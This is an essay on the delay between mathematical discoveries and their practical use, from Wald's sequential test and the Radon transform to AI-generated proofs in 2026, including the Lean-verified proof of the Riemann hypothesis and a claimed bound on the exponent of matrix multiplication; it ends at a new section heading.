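In 1943 a group of statisticians at Columbia University was working on problems for the American military. A naval officer had complained that standard ammunition tests wasted shells, because an experienced observer could often tell how a test would turn out long before it ended. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman took the problem to their colleague Abraham Wald, who found an answer within days.

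Wald's method tests one item at a time and keeps a running score, which starts at 1. Suppose that 10% of the items in a good batch are defective and 30% in a bad one. An item drawn from the bad batch is three times as likely to be defective, so each defective item multiplies the score by 3. Each sound item multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the inspector accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, he rejects the batch when the score passes 19 and accepts it when the score falls below 1/19. Three defective items in a row raise the score to 27, which is enough to reject the batch. Twelve sound items in a row are enough to accept it. Wald calculated that such tests typically need about half as many items as a test whose length is fixed beforehand.

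By 1945 the American military was using the method to inspect supplies. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz published the proof that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer items on average. The method therefore took at most two years to go from mathematics to use, and proving its optimality faster would not have shortened that delay.

Much important mathematics began in a similar way. Wu cites Newton's calculus, which developed alongside his physics, Joseph Fourier's analysis of heat, and the origins of probability in gambling and insurance. These cases are less surprising than the other kind, which may be why people tell them less often. The table's dates for elliptic functions and Boolean algebra also come from Wu.

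| Mathematics | First major use | Delay in years | What else people needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, 1801 | RSA, 1977 | 176 | Computers, networks, the idea of a public key |
| Elliptic functions, 1829 | Elliptic-curve cryptography, 1985 | 156 | The same, and algorithms on these curves |
| Boolean algebra, 1847 | Theory of digital circuits, 1938 | 91 | Electrical switching circuits |
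| Riemann's geometry, 1854 | General relativity, 1915 | 61 | Special relativity, a new idea about gravity |
| Radon transform, 1917 | First CT scan of a patient, 1971 | 54 | Computers, X-ray detectors |
| Wald's sequential test, 1943 | Military inspection, by 1945 | At most 2 | Someone to bring Wald the question |

### When the proof came after the use

Sometimes people use a method for years before anyone proves that it works. In the 1880s and 1890s Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English engineer, solved equations about telegraph lines by treating the instruction "differentiate with respect to time" as if it were a number, p. Take a quantity y that starts at 0 and obeys dy/dt + y = 1. Heaviside would have written this as (p + 1)y = 1 and solved it by ordinary algebra:

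```
y = 1/(1 + p) = 1/p − 1/p² + 1/p³ − …
  = t − t²/2 + t³/6 − …
  = 1 − e^(−t)
```

The second line treats division by p as integration from time 0, so 1/p becomes t and 1/p² becomes t²/2. The answer is correct, but Heaviside had no general proof that he could expand an instruction as if it were a fraction. The Royal Society refused to publish part of his work in 1894. Thomas Bromwich gave a rigorous justification in 1916, and engineers later adopted a related technique, the Laplace transform, which comes with conditions for when the steps are valid. Proof eventually made the method safer and easier to teach, but Heaviside had used it to get correct answers decades earlier.

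Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, is a more recent example. Adam, one of the most widely used procedures for adjusting a network during training, came out in 2014 with a proof that it would converge on good answers under certain conditions. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar found a mistake in the proof and a simple problem that meets those conditions but on which Adam settles on a bad answer. They proposed a corrected version, but the original remained a standard choice. A proof assistant would have caught the mistake in 2014, but that probably wouldn't have changed the history of deep learning much.

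Users of both Heaviside's calculus and Adam could try the method and see whether it worked. An engineer could compare a calculated current with a measured one, and a programmer can watch a network's error go down. Such trials are much less reassuring when failures are rare, damaging or hard to notice. RSA can encrypt and decrypt messages perfectly for years while somebody else reads them, so successful use is little evidence that it is secure. Nobody has proved that RSA is secure either, since that would require proving that there is no fast way to split large numbers into primes.

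### The theorems that nobody used

Famous cases are a biased sample in more than one way. The most serious problem is that we don't know how many theorems they were drawn from. Suppose ten results from the nineteenth century eventually had major uses outside mathematics. The success rate would be 1% if mathematicians proved 1,000 results in that century and 0.01% if they proved 100,000, and a list of the ten successes would not show which.

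The delays in such lists are biased too. Long delays attract attention because they make good stories, such as a useless curiosity that turns out two centuries later to protect bank payments. Recent delays look shorter than they are, because a theorem from 1990 that someone will first apply in 2090 can't be on any list yet. So we can't average the delays in the table above to estimate how long mathematics takes to become useful.

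Wu argues that the successes are also misleading because other fields mostly adopted basic concepts, not advanced theorems. Cryptographers need modular arithmetic and elliptic curves at roughly an undergraduate level, which is little evidence that a new paper in arithmetic geometry will be useful. He sorts mathematics into foundational tools that are often useful, classical theory that is sometimes useful, and frontier research that is useful only to other mathematicians.

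The last part of this claim goes too far. Elliptic functions were at the frontier in 1829, and they look like part of the toolkit today because people have had two centuries to simplify and teach them. But Wu's observation is a problem for anyone who expects a cascade. If other fields mainly adopt new concepts, proving many more theorems will help them only if it also produces more concepts worth adopting. According to Collas, no AI system yet produces such concepts.

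Wu discusses the reply that nobody in 1850 could have known which abstractions would matter in 1915, so a society that wants an occasional advance like general relativity has to fund a lot of mathematics that is never applied. This is a good argument for funding some exploratory mathematics. But it doesn't show how much doubling the number of theorems would be worth. Estimating that would require data on ordinary research as well as on the successes.

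### Tracing patents back to papers

The best-known attempt to include ordinary research is a 2017 study in *Science* by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. It used citations to link nearly 5 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 and 32 million scientific papers from 1945 to 2013 into a network (Madhusoodanan, 2017, *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office*). If a patent cites a paper, the paper is at distance 1. If the patent cites a physics paper that cites a theorem, the paper with the theorem is at distance 2, and so on.

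Of the papers cited at least once, 80% connected to some later patent, and 61% of patents connected back to a paper. Patents were less likely to directly cite papers in mathematics than in any other field, but mathematics had substantial indirect links to patents. This is roughly what one would expect if mathematics reaches industry through physics, statistics and computer science, so studies of direct citations alone will miss much of its influence.

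Patents came on average about six years after the papers they cited directly, and indirect links typically took less than 20 years. Jones concluded that discoveries pay off "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years in the future". These delays are much shorter than those in the famous cases, but the figures cover all of science except the social sciences and count only papers that connected to a patent. The data also start in 1945, so they exclude the long delays in the table, which follow Radon's 1917 paper and the earlier work of Gauss and Euler.

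The 80% is also easy to overinterpret. If every paper received ten citations, with no overlap, a single paper would have 10 descendants at one step, 100 at two and 10,000 at four, and it would be surprising if none of them ever led to a patent. A citation may mean that the later work relied on the paper, but it may also be a courtesy to a colleague or a pointer to background reading. Even when an inventor did rely on the paper, the citation doesn't show whether they could have managed without it.

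Other features of the method probably make mathematics look less useful than it is. Engineers don't cite Euler when they use his theorem, because it is in every textbook. Many uses of mathematics never lead to a patent, and patent law generally doesn't protect a formula by itself. It's hard to say which of these errors is larger. The study is good evidence that research papers and inventions form a connected network, and that mathematics is usually some distance from the inventions in it. It can't show what would happen to inventions if mathematicians proved twice as much.

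### Counting the people who use mathematics

Deloitte produced the first of the UK estimates mentioned in the previous section for a government research council. It estimated that the mathematical sciences accounted for 2.8 million jobs and £208 billion of output in 2010, or about 16% of the British economy.

Deloitte went through the official list of more than 350 occupations and picked 70 that either produce mathematical research or directly use tools derived from it. It reduced the headcount for some of these, sometimes to zero, then used a model of the economy to estimate how much the remaining workers produced. The count includes all 327,500 software professionals, all 22,600 pilots and flight engineers, and 45,600 credit controllers, but excludes architects. University teachers, who include most academic mathematicians, contribute 13,200 jobs, less than half a percent of the total.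 Deloitte admits that the adjustments are partly subjective and calls its estimates indicative.

Pilots depend on mathematics, but they would have flown the same routes with the same instruments in 2010 even if mathematicians had proved nothing that year. To measure the effect of new theorems, we would have to compare the economy as it is with one that had fewer of them. Deloitte says that such a comparison "was not necessary", because mathematics is so heavily ingrained in economic activity. This dependence makes the comparison difficult and also explains why the total is so large. Deloitte also points out that the further back one looks for relevant research, the larger the share of the economy one can attribute to mathematics. Builders, for example, still use Pythagoras' theorem, which is more than 2,000 years old.

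Newer estimates have the same limitation. The £495 billion from the previous section is the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences' total for 2023. Wonkhe presented it as more than double Deloitte's figure, but the share of the economy rose only from 16% to 20%. The Academy then changed its methods and data for 2024. The London Mathematical Society's *Mathematical sciences contribute £495 billion a year to the UK economy* gives 4.2 million workers for 2023, while the new count for 2024 is 5.11 million, with slightly lower output of £489 billion. Britain can hardly have gained about 900,000 mathematical workers in a year, so most of the change must come from how the Academy counts them.

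The Academy also estimates that 1% more such workers could be worth £5 billion, according to the London Mathematical Society's *AcadMathSci*. This is about 1% of £489 billion, so the estimate seems to assume that the new workers would otherwise have produced nothing. The gain would be smaller if they came from other jobs. According to the same notice, mathematical workers are 27% more productive than others. If a worker who moved became 27% more productive, the gain would be only 0.27/1.27, or about 21%, of their new output, which would reduce the £5 billion to roughly £1 billion. Even this is an estimate of the value of more mathematically trained workers, not of new theorems.

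### What the delays were made of

None of these measurements separates the time people spent waiting for a proof from the time they spent waiting for other things, so we have to return to the individual cases. A use can't begin until the last of its ingredients is available. If Radon had published in 1907 instead of 1917, the first patient would still have had a scan in 1971. This is the bottleneck formula from the previous section, with dates in place of shares of time. In all three of the long delays above, the theorem was among the first ingredients available, so proving it sooner would only have made the delay longer.

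The obvious objection to these cases is selection bias. People tell these stories because the mathematics came first and later found an unexpected use, so the stories leave out fields that are stuck for lack of a theorem. We should also look for cases where engineers knew what mathematics they wanted and couldn't get it.

In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that a noisy telephone line or radio link has a maximum rate at which messages can get through with almost no errors, and that error-correcting codes close to this limit exist. His proof didn't provide a practical code, and engineers searched for decades before Claude Berrou and his colleagues came close to the limit with turbo codes in 1993. Turbo codes came out of engineering experiments, and much of the theory followed later. Robert Gallager had already described a family of codes with similar promise in his 1960 doctoral thesis, but they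 required too much computation for the hardware of the time, and most engineers forgot about them until the mid-1990s. Better mathematics could have saved some of the 45 years between Shannon's proof and turbo codes, but slow hardware and the neglect of Gallager's work account for a large part of them.

In some of these cases, researchers had forgotten, or never knew, the mathematics they needed. Cormack spent years on a problem that Radon had solved before Cormack was born, and Einstein lacked an identity that was already in print. An AI system that reads the whole literature and recognises an old theorem in a new problem could have helped both of them. This ability is different from proving new theorems, and in this small sample it might have been more useful. It would also help with problems like Wald's, where the main obstacle was getting a practical question to somebody who could answer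 it.

A better reason to expect shorter delays in future is that some of the ingredients missing in the past are now available. Cocks and Gallager were limited to the computers of their day, and Radon had none. A mathematician who finds a faster algorithm now can publish code the same day, and anyone with a laptop can run it. For results that need only software, the proof or algorithm could be the last ingredient, and the long delays of the past are then a poor guide. Other results still need hardware. For example, a theorem about the equations of plasma can't help produce electricity without a fusion reactor.

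## What AI systems have proved since 2025, and who can use the proofs

In the historical cases, a missing proof seldom held another field back. But people wrote all of those proofs, and AI systems can now produce some research-level proofs in hours.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and several AI systems claimed gold-medal scores a year later. The organisers of the Olympiad already know the answers, and a gifted teenager can solve the problems in an afternoon. The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, lists an early step beyond such problems in its timeline for October 2025, when a "vibe-coded" Lean proof settled number 707 in the collection of open questions that Paul Erdős left behind. (Vibe coding means describing a program to an AI system and letting it write the code.)

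In February 2026 the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize a much harder theorem about sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal balls can fill a space. Maryna Viazovska proved in 2016 which arrangement is best in eight dimensions, and soon afterwards she and several colleagues did the same for 24. Math, Inc.'s formal proof is about 200,000 lines of Lean. It proved nothing new, since nobody seriously doubted Viazovska's theorem, but it showed that AI could turn a research paper into code that the kernel accepts. Anthropic later used Claude to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, according to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026).

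AI systems also began to settle open questions. Avigad and colleagues, seven mathematicians who work on formal proof, praise two results in particular. One is OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The other is Anthropic's work on the zeros of a function that Bernhard Riemann studied. They say both results improved mathematicians' understanding and that others then built on them.

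### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that some quantity in it becomes infinite in a finite time. Solutions of a much simpler equation, dy/dt = y², can blow up. If y starts at 1, then y = 1/(1 − t), which grows without bound as t approaches 1. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer to the Navier–Stokes question, which is one of its Millennium Prize Problems.

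On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found solutions that blow up. According to company figures given in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours, plus 17 to formalize and check the proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* mentions a reported cost of $15 million, with 10,000 AI systems working in parallel. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they used about a century of machine time, at about $17 an hour.

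How much people contributed is in dispute. According to Howlett, in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years working out how to cause a blow-up with an outside force. The Clay problem includes a term for this force, but most experts leave it out. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up this method with the help of Anthropic's models, and on 15 August they proved a blow-up for fluids without friction. Buckmaster alleges that rumours of their method then reached OpenAI, which completed the work with a single prompt. OpenAI denies this.

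Whoever is right, Buckmaster and Alpöge were already close, so the result would probably have come fairly soon without OpenAI, though it might have taken much longer without any AI. Avigad and colleagues say there is now little doubt that the solution is correct, and they credit the Lean proof for this, since the ordinary-language version is mostly incomprehensible.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

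On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by its ChatGPT Pro service (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on it. Kontorovich worries about this kind of mistake in long proofs. Lean would have caught the error, but none of the three came with Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

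Estimates of the share of manuscripts with Lean code range from about 40% to 45%. But the code may not prove what the manuscript claims. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, notes that in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. Readers have to check what the code proves, because OpenAI had never said that it covered every main theorem.

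The size of this contribution to mathematics is hard to judge. The 722 manuscripts are few compared with the roughly 100,000 papers mathematicians publish each year, but they claim progress on open questions. Buzzard went through 30 in his own area and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a formal proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Without that list, nobody can work out the model's success rate or see which kinds of problem it can't solve. That information would be more useful than another success to people in other fields who want to know whether AI will soon settle their questions.

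### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is first defined as the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, which equals π²/6 when s is 2. In 1859 Riemann extended it to complex numbers and showed that the points where it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, for well-understood reasons. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all its other zeros have real part ½.

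Each of these other zeros adds a ripple to the number of primes up to x, and the ripple grows roughly like x raised to the real part of the zero. If every real part is ½, the ripples stay close to √x in size. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is off by less than √x × ln x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. At one million this limit is about 550. The estimate there is 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, so the error is 130.

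On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. He released the proof without a paper, as 175,187 files of Lean containing about 17 million lines. By his own account, he steered the work towards a promising approach and Claude then "far outpaced" him. The project took about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO. The Hindustan Times reported that a version in ordinary language, which Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to post, ran to more than 250,000 pages. That figure may not be reliable, since IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says he apologised for a joke about it.

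Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2026. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reports that just before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035. The same post quotes Terence Tao as saying, 35 days before the proof, that the problem needed "something beyond current AI" and might remain unsolved until 2050. Nobody else seems to have been close to a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page manuscript on the problem, but he says it is far from ready. So AI probably brought this theorem forward by years, which is harder to claim for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result.

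### How people checked 17 million lines in a day

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, and the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed the announcement. The communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the statement and the proof separately.

The statement is short enough for anyone to read. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it from Mathlib. With its conditions rearranged, it reads:

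```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → s ≠ 1 →
    (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → s.re = 1 / 2
```

Here `s : ℂ` means that s is a complex number, and `→` means "implies". The three conditions are that s is a zero of the zeta function, that s isn't 1 (where the function has no finite value), and that s isn't one of −2, −4, −6 and so on. The conclusion, `s.re = 1 / 2`, is that the real part of s is ½. Without the third condition the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero whose real part isn't ½.

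The kernel would not detect a wrong definition of `riemannZeta`. If the function were defined so that it never equals zero, for example, the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines. But both the definition and the statement come from Mathlib, where number theorists have examined them carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this work more than a year before there was any proof it could have been tailored to.

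Alpöge's code could still have proved something else under the same name. To rule this out, volunteers put the statement into a separate file that uses only Mathlib, with a placeholder for the proof. Two independent programs compared this file with Alpöge's theorem and confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement.

To check the proof itself, dozens of people compiled the library and obtained identical exported files, each containing the raw proof in about 62 billion bytes. Sutherland confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because Lean lets users add axioms, and anyone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can prove it in one step.

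Several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof, the fastest in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they never accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory. This guarantee matters because Lean's users had learned earlier in 2026 of a bug that affected Lean's soundness. The exported file also cannot run as a program, so malicious code hidden in the library couldn't have interfered with the checkers.

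Five of the 175,187 files exceeded one checker's limit on the number of steps, but passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped because they didn't support one construction in the proof, not because they found an error.

The joint announcement covers only the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge's library also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These are relatives of the zeta function that sort primes by remainder. For example, 1 − 1/3^s + 1/5^s − 1/7^s + … distinguishes primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 from those that leave 3. The generalized hypothesis says that the corresponding zeros of all these functions also have real part ½.

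The evidence for this version is nearly as strong, though this version lacks the communities' joint certificate. Sutherland's checks covered it, as did Rubinstein's at the University of Waterloo. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports finding no errors and explains why the formal statement has the intended meaning. Some mathematicians also use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about a much larger family of functions. Nobody has proved that claim, and Alpöge says only that he expects to extend the method further with more time.

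IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that, as of December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize and no journal had published a complete human-readable account. It also reports that the prize's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

### Does a proof nobody understands help anybody else?

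Buzzard told the Hindustan Times that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". For some purposes, knowing that it is correct is enough. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results now hold without that assumption, so someone can use Schoenfeld's limit, for example, without reading Alpöge's code.

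Most people who would act on these results could already do so without a proof. Computers had checked more than ten trillion zeros of the Riemann zeta function without finding an exception, and few mathematicians expected one. A programmer who needed the generalized Riemann hypothesis to guarantee that an algorithm was fast could run the algorithm and time it, much as engineers tested Heaviside's calculus by using it. A proof is more useful when experts disagree about the answer.

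Other people need the method of a proof. A physicist who wants a similar bound for a different function, for example, may learn nothing from the truth of the Riemann hypothesis, but might be able to adapt the argument with a few changes. Hector Pasten, a number theorist in Chile, thinks that a proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone", if it were correct and people understood it.

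Nobody knows yet how much of the proof is new. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won a Fields Medal, said it was too early to tell whether it contains a deep new concept or mostly combines existing techniques. His colleague Jonathan Keating thought at first glance that it used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Researchers had found many familiar ideas in that earlier proof. Whether the new proof contains a new concept matters outside number theory because other fields have borrowed mostly concepts from mathematics.

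One machine-written argument has already helped someone at another company reach a much bigger result. According to thezvi, the timeline in Alpöge's announcement begins with an argument that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends 41 days later, on 16 November, with the generalized hypothesis. This is good evidence that mathematicians can build on AI proofs quickly, even when the write-ups are poor. But the person who did this was an expert in the same field and had a frontier AI model.

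Many mathematicians are angry about the write-ups. Infobae reports more than 8,000 signatures on a statement that OpenAI rushed out the Navier–Stokes result without properly explaining it or citing earlier work. An independent advisory group of mathematicians then published recommendations on how AI companies should release results. After the October manuscripts appeared, the Association for Human Mathematics called the release a display of power rather than scholarship and asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI.

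Some of this dispute is about credit, which matters a great deal to mathematicians but little to an engineer who wants to apply a theorem. The complaints about readability are relevant to other fields. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his own favourite problems. A chemist would have little chance of understanding it. Opinions differ, though. Pasten thought the manuscripts he looked at cited other authors better than critics suggested, and according to Infobae, Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics.

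### Why formal proofs don't simply add up to a library

A formal proof could also help by becoming part of a library. If Mathlib contained every theorem in algebraic geometry, an AI system or a person could cite them to prove new ones, and a physicist could check a derivation without first formalizing a century of mathematics. AI-written code may not provide this automatically.

So far, AI-generated proofs mostly haven't replaced mathematicians' own formalizations. When Math, Inc. produced its sphere-packing proof, a team of mathematicians was already formalizing the eight-dimensional case. Avigad and colleagues say that the team tried to clean up the AI's code, decided it wasn't worth the trouble, and threw it away. The team continued with its own version, still with plenty of help from AI. Buzzard likewise does not plan to stop his own formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which follows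 a more modern proof than Anthropic's.

This is partly because definitions have to match. For example, one person might define an odd number as 2k + 1, and another as a number that leaves remainder 1 on division by 2. A theorem about one definition doesn't apply to the other until somebody proves that they agree. That is trivial for odd numbers, but two libraries may build advanced objects in such different ways that connecting them is a research project. Mathlib's contributors try to choose one definition, make it general enough for many uses, and prove the basic facts about it once. An AI system that only has to finish one proof doesn't need to do this.

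Alpöge's proof is also 17 million lines long, nearly eight times the length of all of Mathlib in May 2026. A reviewer who read 100 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 85 years to read it.

The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to the ordinary proof's length. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) suggests that it is very large in theoretical computer science, which would explain why so few theorems there have formal proofs. AI removes most of the effort of writing the extra lines, but anyone who wants to maintain the code still has to work with them.

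One response is to build libraries that AI writes and maintains. In November the start-up Axiom announced a formal version of the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that Axiom's agents turned about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines of Lean, or roughly 2,100 lines per page. Axiom designed the code for reuse and says it took care to preserve the links between theorems. We can't tell from the company's own account whether other people will be able to build on it, but if they can, that would be a much better sign for a cascade than another isolated proof.

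Reuse also makes it harder to know what a theorem means. Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is decent evidence that no group is missing from the list, because a gap would make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that the definitions are strict enough. If one entry on the list accidentally described every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and easy to prove, but uninformative. This problem didn't arise for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already had everything needed to state it.

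Avigad and colleagues fear that a rush to formalize everything could produce expensive libraries that nobody uses and set the field back decades. That seems too pessimistic about old mathematics, since people can ignore bad code and start again, as the sphere-packing team did. Their worry about incentives is more convincing. Once a company has announced that a theorem is formalized, it may be hard to find money or students to formalize it properly.

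A mathematician who only wants to check a paper can ignore most of these problems. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, uses AI to translate his own results into Lean, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a frontier model. He knows what he meant to prove, so he can check that the formal statement matches, and he doesn't need other people to be able to use the code. Buzzard says he wouldn't have believed this ordinary use of autoformalization in 2024. It may be more useful than any of the famous theorems to a scientist with a long derivation to check, provided that Mathlib covers the mathematics.

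### Machines can shorten proofs too

One reply to complaints about unreadable proofs is that AI can improve the proofs. Alpöge predicted in his announcement that others would simplify his argument enormously. Soon afterwards, on 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new version that proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein checked it, and by the next day six kernels had accepted it.

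This is about 220 times shorter than the original, and it arrived within five days. At 100 lines an hour, our imaginary reviewer would now need 19 weeks instead of 85 years. That comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because Sernau's group also released an edition meant for reading, which has about 300,000 lines. Still, it shows that the length of a first machine-written proof is a poor guide to how long the argument has to be. It also weakens the case against merging AI proofs into Mathlib, though a shorter proof may still use definitions that don't fit the library.

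Explaining the proof has been slower. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, with one hard estimate at its centre. The estimate shows that a combination of sums over prime numbers never rises much above √x along certain stretches, which can start arbitrarily far out. A nontrivial zero of the zeta function with real part greater than ½ would make the combination rise further, so no such zero exists. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part ½, so none can have a smaller real part either.

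This outline leaves out how Alpöge and Claude proved the estimate. On 22 November, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, to explain the proof in the language of classical number theory. The guide reduces the estimate to 13 hypotheses but proves none of them outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gave a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis from a bound on primes, but did not derive the arithmetic part of that bound. Both accounts rely on Lean for the hardest step.

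Yates suggests that producing mathematics may no longer be much of a bottleneck if AI can generate proofs in huge numbers. The first two weeks after Alpöge's announcement fit this view. Checking the proof took a day and shortening it took five, but there was still no complete explanation when Holtz posted her paper. A field that only needs the theorem to be true could have started using it on 21 November, while a field that needs the new idea still had to wait for someone to write it down.

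## Algorithms and optimisation: from theorem to working program

Theorems about algorithms should reach users faster than most, because programmers need only software to try them. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, counts 73 papers on theoretical computer science in the October release from OpenAI's unreleased model, including methods for multiplying whole numbers and for scheduling jobs on three machines. On 24 November OpenAI added papers on matrix multiplication and linear programming, two calculations in constant use worldwide.

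### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices means combining each row of the first with each column of the second. For example, the row (1, 2) and the column (3, 4) give 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. If both matrices have n rows and n columns, the textbook method requires n² such combinations with n multiplications each, or n³ multiplications in total. Computer graphics, scientific simulations and AI models depend heavily on this operation.

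Fewer multiplications are enough. For example, computing ac, bd and ad + bc directly takes four multiplications, but ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd, so three are enough if we do some extra additions. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a similar trick that multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. It also works when the four entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix, so the saving compounds. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the textbook method takes about 1.07 billion multiplications and Strassen's about 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*. In general, Strassen's method takes about n^2.807 multiplications for n × n matrices, where the exact exponent is log₂ 7 (Dumas and Pan, 2016).

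By 2024 other researchers had lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to about 2.371. It can't go below 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, and many researchers suspected that methods could get arbitrarily close to 2. In October OpenAI's model reached 9/4, or 2.25. The paper of 24 November claims that no method can achieve a lower exponent. Together, the October and November results would settle the exponent at exactly 2.25, as Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.

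The November paper contains a limit, not a faster method. Some coverage was unclear about this. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) presented the result as having promising practical impact, and suggested that faster matrix algorithms could fundamentally change how AI is trained. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* was more careful and told readers not to expect faster chatbots overnight. The limit can still be useful, because researchers can stop looking for an exponent of 2.1. But it covers only exact multiplication, and many applications can tolerate small errors.

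The proof uses a seemingly unrelated problem, checking whether a list contains any repeats. A circuit can do this by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. The paper argues that if the matrix exponent were below 2.25, many such circuits could be compressed into a single circuit too small to do the job. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that this argument includes another theorem, which OpenAI had not announced. For an input of size n, any circuit of logic gates that checks for repeats needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. All earlier bounds for general circuits on comparable problems grew only in proportion to n, and researchers had been trying to improve on that since the early 1970s. According to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), Zamir thinks the circuit bound may be more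 important than the matrix result.

In early December some parts of the paper had much better support than others. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that the Lean code covers only circuits without division. That gap is probably small, since Strassen showed in 1973 that division hardly helps with such calculations. The bound on logic gates is less secure. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that nobody had fully verified it, though a separate preprint on the bound appeared on 4 December.

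Kasanmascheff reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun believes the exponent is 2, which contradicts OpenAI's result. A method with exponent 2 would presumably not need division, so it would contradict the part of that result that Lean has checked.

### How large a matrix has to be

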